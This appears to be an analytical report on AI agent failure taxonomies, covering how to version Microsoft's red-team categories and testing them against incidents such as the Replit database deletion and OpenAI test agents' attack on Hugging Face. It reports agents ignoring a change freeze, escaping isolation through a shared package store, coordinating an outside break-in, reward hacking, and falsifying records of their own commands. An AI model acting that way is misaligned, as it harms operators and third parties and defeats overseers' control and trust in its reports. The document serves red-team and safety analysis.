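Revising a taxonomy makes old findings harder to compare with new ones. Suppose a team recorded 60 XPIA findings last year and gets the same results this year, but now uses Microsoft's new categories and files 38 under XPIA, 12 under goal hijacking and 10 under visual attacks. The relabeling alone would make XPIA findings appear to fall by more than a third.

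The most reliable solution is to relabel the old findings. This takes time, and it works only if the records contain enough detail. If a tester wrote only that "a web page" contained the instruction, nobody can later tell whether the agent saw it on the screen or read it in the page's code. A team should therefore keep the traces as well as the category names, where privacy rules allow.

If there are too many findings to reread, the team can label a random sample under both versions and calculate a conversion ratio:

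ratio = findings in the category under the new version / findings in it under the old version

If 50 findings in the sample were XPIA under the old version, 32 of them still are under the new one, and no other findings move into XPIA, the ratio is 32/50 = 0.64. Last year's 60 findings then correspond to about 38 under the new version, so the apparent fall disappears. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.50 to 0.76, so last year's comparable figure could be anywhere from 30 to 46. The ratio may also no longer apply if the team starts testing a different mix of agents.

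Some changes require much more work than others, so each new version should come with a mapping table that links old entries to new ones and lists the type of each change.

| Change | Example | What to do with old findings |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | "Tool compromise" becomes "function compromise" | Update the name, if the definition is the same |
| Addition | Capability disclosure | Search the old records for cases that testers filed elsewhere or left out |
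| Split | Goal hijacking separates from agent compromise | Reread everything in the old category |
| Merger | "Infinite loops" and "memory leaks" become "resource exhaustion" | Relabel automatically, but keep the old labels |
| Retirement | An attack on a protocol that nobody uses any more | Keep the findings, but accept no new ones |

A renamed category may also have a different scope. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists the ATLAS technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" with its former name, "LLM Plugin Compromise", which lets people find earlier reports. But the new name suggests a wider range of cases, because an attacker can make an agent use a tool without compromising the tool. So a team should check the definitions before combining counts recorded under the two names.

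### Version numbers, retirement and review

ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacker behaviour, is a good model for handling versions. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 13 October 2026 as the start date for version 20 and provides separate change logs from 19.2 to 20.0 and from 20.0 to 20.1. The logs also come in a machine-readable format, so a company can update its records without comparing two lists by hand.

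A red team could use version numbers to warn people when old findings need relabelling. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 would mean clearer wording or an addition that doesn't move existing findings. A change from 2.1 to 3.0 would mean that some old findings now belong in different categories. By this rule, Microsoft was right to call its revision 2.0. Researchers should also name the version they use. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, cite Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper, so readers shouldn't assume their criticisms cover the seven additions.

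Each entry also needs an identifier that stays the same if its name changes. ATLAS and ATT&CK both use them. Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper uses different names for the same entry in different places, and identifiers would have prevented any confusion.

A retired entry should stay in the taxonomy but be closed to new findings. In version 20, MITRE restored a technique for getting malicious apps onto phones that had last appeared in version 11. If MITRE had reused the old identifier for something else, reports from the two periods would have been mixed up. A team should retire an entry only if it duplicates another or if the feature it depends on has disappeared. A lack of recent findings isn't a good enough reason, because testers may have stopped looking.

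Microsoft says it will update its taxonomy as evidence develops, but it gives no date or criteria for the next revision. It expects new failures as agents gain larger long-term memories, create other agents by themselves and act in the physical world. A team could agree on more definite triggers for a review:

- Agents gain a component or ability that no entry mentions.
- Testers answer "none of these" for similar failures in three unrelated systems.
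- A single category takes in more than a quarter of all findings.
- Two testers repeatedly disagree about the same boundary.
- A serious failure doesn't fit any entry, even if it has happened only once.
- A year has passed since the last review.

The numbers are arbitrary, and a team should adjust them to how much it tests. The annual review is useful even if nothing else prompts one, because testers who work from the taxonomy may not notice what it lacks.

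A team can update its taxonomy frequently and still keep its categories fairly stable. It could add provisional entries every month, as MITRE's release schedule would allow, and let testers use them alongside the established ones. Once a year, it could decide which provisional entries to keep, publish the mapping table and relabel the old findings all at once. Until then, every finding would keep a label from the established version, so the year's trends would remain comparable.

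## Do the taxonomies cover the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Incidents that happen after Microsoft's red team publishes a version of its taxonomy are a fair test of that version, because the team can't have fitted its categories to them. In July 2025, three months after the first version, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In July 2026, a month after the revision, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither incident involved an outside attacker.

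### How to run the test

The tester starts with the taxonomy's wording at the time of the incident. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to interpret an old entry based on what happened later.

The tester then describes what happened, in order and in ordinary words, avoiding terms such as "hijacked" or "excessive" that already classify the event. The order is needed to judge whether a safeguard would have acted in time. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate from an agent's logs how a change to its safeguards would affect risk. In the paper's example, a new approval rule would stop the agent at a certain step. If the log records only that harm occurred, nobody can tell whether it happened before that step, too early for the rule to prevent it.

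Next, the tester splits the event into parts, because otherwise one matching entry would make the whole event look covered. The tester then compares each part with the definitions. A part *fits* if it meets every condition in a definition. It fits *loosely* if the tester has to ignore a condition or stretch the meaning of a word. Otherwise it has *no place*. Ideally, two people do this separately and publish their disagreements.

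Two famous incidents can't show what percentage of failures a taxonomy covers. Public accounts also leave out details that matter for classification. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently.

### The Replit database

According to press reports compiled by Wang and colleagues, a company founder using Replit's agent had declared a freeze on changes. Despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted the production database, which held the company's real data. It then reported that it had done this "without permission". Zhao and colleagues cite a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that Replit separated its development databases from its production databases only after the deletion.

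The table compares the event with the April 2025 taxonomy. The verdicts are the author's own.

| What happened | Closest 2025 entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a database that nobody had asked it to delete | Excessive agency | Fits |
| An agent doing development work could reach live data | Insufficient isolation | Fits |
| The agent acted against an explicit and repeated order | Misinterpretation of instructions | Fits loosely, because nothing shows that the agent misread the order |
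| Nothing enforced the freeze or made the agent ask first | Human-in-the-loop bypass | No place, because the definition requires a threat actor |

The taxonomy covers this incident reasonably well. A team that had considered *excessive agency* and *insufficient isolation* before July 2025 would have had two good reasons to keep the agent away from live data.

A tester who matched the Replit case to sample scenarios instead of definitions might choose *prioritisation leading to user safety issues*, whose sample scenario has an agent wiping a database to make room for new records. Accounts of the case don't establish why the agent ran the commands, so this match is loose too.

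The agent's violation of the freeze is harder to classify. Excessive agency doesn't distinguish an agent that lacked guidance from one that had been told to stop, and the two cases need different tests. For the second, a tester would give the agent a standing order, then a task that is easier to finish by breaking that order. Wang and colleagues do have a category for this case, *insufficient control*, which means that users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. They place the Replit incident there. Microsoft added seven categories in June 2026, 11 months after the deletion, but none of them covers an agent that disobeys an order to stop.

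In another 2025 incident, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. *Incorrect permissions* fits this event. The name *Human-in-the-loop bypass* also fits, but the definition doesn't, because Bryan and colleagues define it as something a threat actor does. (These classifications are also this report's own.) Microsoft could fix this by defining the entry as any consequential action that gets past a required approval, then recording separately whether an attacker caused it.

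### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

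Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

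Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The two reports differ on the motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The disagreement doesn't affect the classification, because in both accounts the agents were "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

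The next table uses the June 2026 version and assumes that Microsoft kept the older definitions. The verdicts are again the author's own.

| What happened | Closest entry in version 2.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet | Insufficient isolation | Fits |
| Agents broke into another company's systems | Excessive agency | Fits, although they used access that nobody had given them |
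| Agents read other agents' messages and joined the attack | Goal hijacking; XPIA | Fits loosely, because the messages redirected them but no outside adversary was involved |
| Agents that should have been separate formed an organised group | None | No place |
| Agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task | None | No place, because misalignment appears only as an effect |
| Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions | Insufficient transparency and accountability | Fits loosely, because the entry doesn't clearly cover deliberate falsification |

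*Goal hijacking* is the most debatable of these. OpenAI says messages between the models caused some to deviate from their goal, which is close to Microsoft's definition. But that definition describes a silent change of goal through instructions that seem to serve the task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

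Attempts to falsify records deserve their own entry. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent had substituted a different command for the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, but neither report makes this clear. Both groups found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, with little or no sign of trying to deceive people. Falsified records are also a problem for anyone who builds a taxonomy from traces, since that method assumes the traces are accurate.

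### Failures without an attacker

Most of Microsoft's entries for groups of agents describe attacks on the group. All six novel security failures from 2025 involve an attacker or a malicious agent, and so does *inter-agent trust escalation*, the 2026 addition about delegated work. Two older entries, on harmful language in messages between agents and on loss of data provenance, don't require an attacker, but neither covers agents that start working together against their operator's wishes.

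A tester could treat the agents as the threat actor. This makes sense for Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in from outside. It doesn't work for OpenAI, because Microsoft defines the threat actor as someone who manipulates the agent, and nobody had manipulated these agents. OWASP's list avoids this problem because its entry for rogue agents includes those that drift without an attacker.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned". Bryan and colleagues define agent misalignment as pursuing a purpose that the user or creator doesn't want. They classify it as an effect of failures, not as a failure mode. They say it can result from an attack or arise "benignly" from flaws in the data or the model. However, they list it as an effect only under the six novel security failures, so they don't list the benign kind as a possible result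 of any failure.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were already looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, and this led them to probe the barriers around them. A tester who files the incident under *insufficient isolation* in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would reverse that order and record misalignment as a result of the weak isolation.

The order affects what people repair. An entry for weak isolation leads to stronger barriers, which OpenAI is building. But OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it. So it also plans to change its training and alignment checks, which someone analyzing only isolation would be unlikely to propose. Effects also have no row in a coverage matrix, so nobody has to plan a test for them.

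"Misalignment" would be too broad as a failure mode, because its definition could cover the Replit deletion, every successful goal hijacking and much of the rest of the list. It also depends on what an agent is trying to do, which testers may judge differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* uses a narrower failure mode, deceptive alignment, but that also depends on an agent's hidden aims.

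Entries based on behaviour that testers can see would work better. The Hugging Face incident suggests three:

- The agent seeks a passing score by a route that its instructions rule out.
- Agents communicate through a channel that nobody set up for that purpose.
- The agent alters or fakes the record of its own actions.

A tester can check each of these against a trace or an independent log without deciding what the agent wanted.

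### Does a security taxonomy need to cover this?

It arguably doesn't. Bryan and colleagues exclude failures that an agent inherits from its model unless the agent's work adds something new, and reward hacking comes from training. The incident also took place in a laboratory test, where the agents ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of over 100. A red team that tests finished products might never see a similar failure.

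Supporters of this view could add that a good barrier, such as a sandbox, should stop an agent whether it is acting on a stranger's orders or on its own.

The argument about scope is weak, because Microsoft's taxonomy also includes safety failures, and Bryan and colleagues set out to cover future systems. Working as a group also clearly added something to the agents' underlying tendency to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

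The argument about barriers is better, and it may be enough for an engineer choosing controls, but it is less convincing for a red team planning tests. Someone testing isolation with an outside attacker in mind would feed the agents hostile content. But OpenAI's agents got out after receiving impossible tasks, a long time to work on them and a way to reach one another. A team could mark isolation as tested without having tried those conditions.

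### Red-team rankings and field data

Incidents show whether a failure has a place in a taxonomy, but not how often it occurs. Microsoft has published two kinds of evidence on frequency. Its red team ranked bypass of human approval as the failure it exploited most consistently. Its 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, includes data on attacks against AI systems running on Azure, the company's cloud service. A legal commentary on Mondaq summarises these data, which Microsoft collected over 90 days:

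| Category | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious link injection through model and tool outputs | 52% |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to bypass safety measures | 16% |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% |

These categories make up about 90% of the activity and don't include approval bypass. The two sets of categories describe different things, so this doesn't show that the red team had its priorities backwards.

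One event can involve both malicious link injection and approval bypass, because the first is an attacker's action and the second is a safeguard's failure. For example, a hidden instruction might make an assistant show a user a malicious link, and the user might then approve the action behind it. This would presumably appear as link injection in the Azure data, while a red team could record it as XPIA and approval bypass.

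The Azure figures and the red team's findings also measure different things. The Azure figures are shares of attack activity, and the summary doesn't give the proportion that succeeded, while the red team reported what worked. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to inject links, of which one in 1,000 succeeds, and 50 attempts to bypass approval, of which 40 succeed. Link injection would then account for 99.5% of the activity but only 10 of the 50 successes.

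Differences in how easily attacks are detected probably widen the gap. Security software can compare a link with lists of known malicious addresses, but an action that a tired user has approved looks like any other approved action. The systems under attack may also have been different, since "Azure AI workloads" could include plain chatbots with no approval step to bypass. According to Mondaq, the report describes attackers as only "beginning to explore" direct attacks on companies' agents. The data cover only attacks, so failures like the Replit deletion wouldn't appear in them.

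The two publications do agree about why approval steps fail. The Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on them "a systemic risk", because an attacker can often manipulate the system that decides when to ask for approval. Microsoft's testers used the same weakness in their engagements. Both accounts come from the same company and may rest on the same tests, so they don't independently confirm each other.

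To make the numbers comparable, Microsoft could have its red team label a random sample of the Azure events with the taxonomy's entries. It would also need to count attempts and successes separately.

### Checking against other incidents

Wang and colleagues offer a broader check because they built their 12 failure modes from 695 incidents in two public databases. Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents, and kappa for the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. Four of the modes concern what happens after something goes wrong. The classifications in the right-hand column below are the author's own.

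| Failure mode | Example | Closest entry in Microsoft's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | An agent from the company Lovable wrote a faulty login check that ended up in over 170 apps | None |
| No timely intervention | A Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds | Excessive agency, for the deletion |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop | Excessive agency, for the deletion |
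| No effective repair | Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache and deleted an entire drive partition, most of which couldn't be recovered | Misinterpretation of instructions or excessive agency |

Microsoft's entries describe the mistake in most of these cases, but not the user's inability to notice, stop or undo it. Bryan and colleagues treat monitoring mainly as a mitigation, which is defensible in a list of agent failures. This works less well for the OpenClaw case, because the agent carried on after being told to stop, which is itself an agent failure.

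Wang and colleagues' list has gaps of its own. They took their copy of the databases in June 2026, so the Hugging Face attack is a new case for them too. *Failure goes undetected* fits it well, since OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But the list covers breakdowns between people and agents, so it has no place for agents organising among themselves. (This classification is the author's own.)

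The total also overstates how many incidents involved autonomous agents. In 65% of the incidents, the user was involved at every step, often in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The public databases are incomplete too. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted an existing failure mode. They took this as a sign of saturation, but a sample this small could easily miss an uncommon failure mode.

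Zhao and colleagues studied the conditions that make agents risky, rather than the failures themselves. They had two language models check 30 incidents from 2025 and 2026, and 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, for 20 candidate conditions. Microsoft's taxonomy wasn't among the 23. The researchers then chose six conditions: approval gates, incomplete records, long tasks, new model releases, state shared between agents, and cues that tell an agent it is being tested.

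In the author's reading, three of the six closely match the Hugging Face incident. The agents shared a package store, became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked, and planned around what they thought the scorer would check. Microsoft could add such conditions to its existing entries. For example, *Insufficient isolation* could include a test of whether supposedly separate agents can write to the same tool.

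The survey is weaker evidence that these six characteristics matter most. Zhao and colleagues chose them partly because their method could analyse each one. They acknowledge that this makes the selection partly circular.
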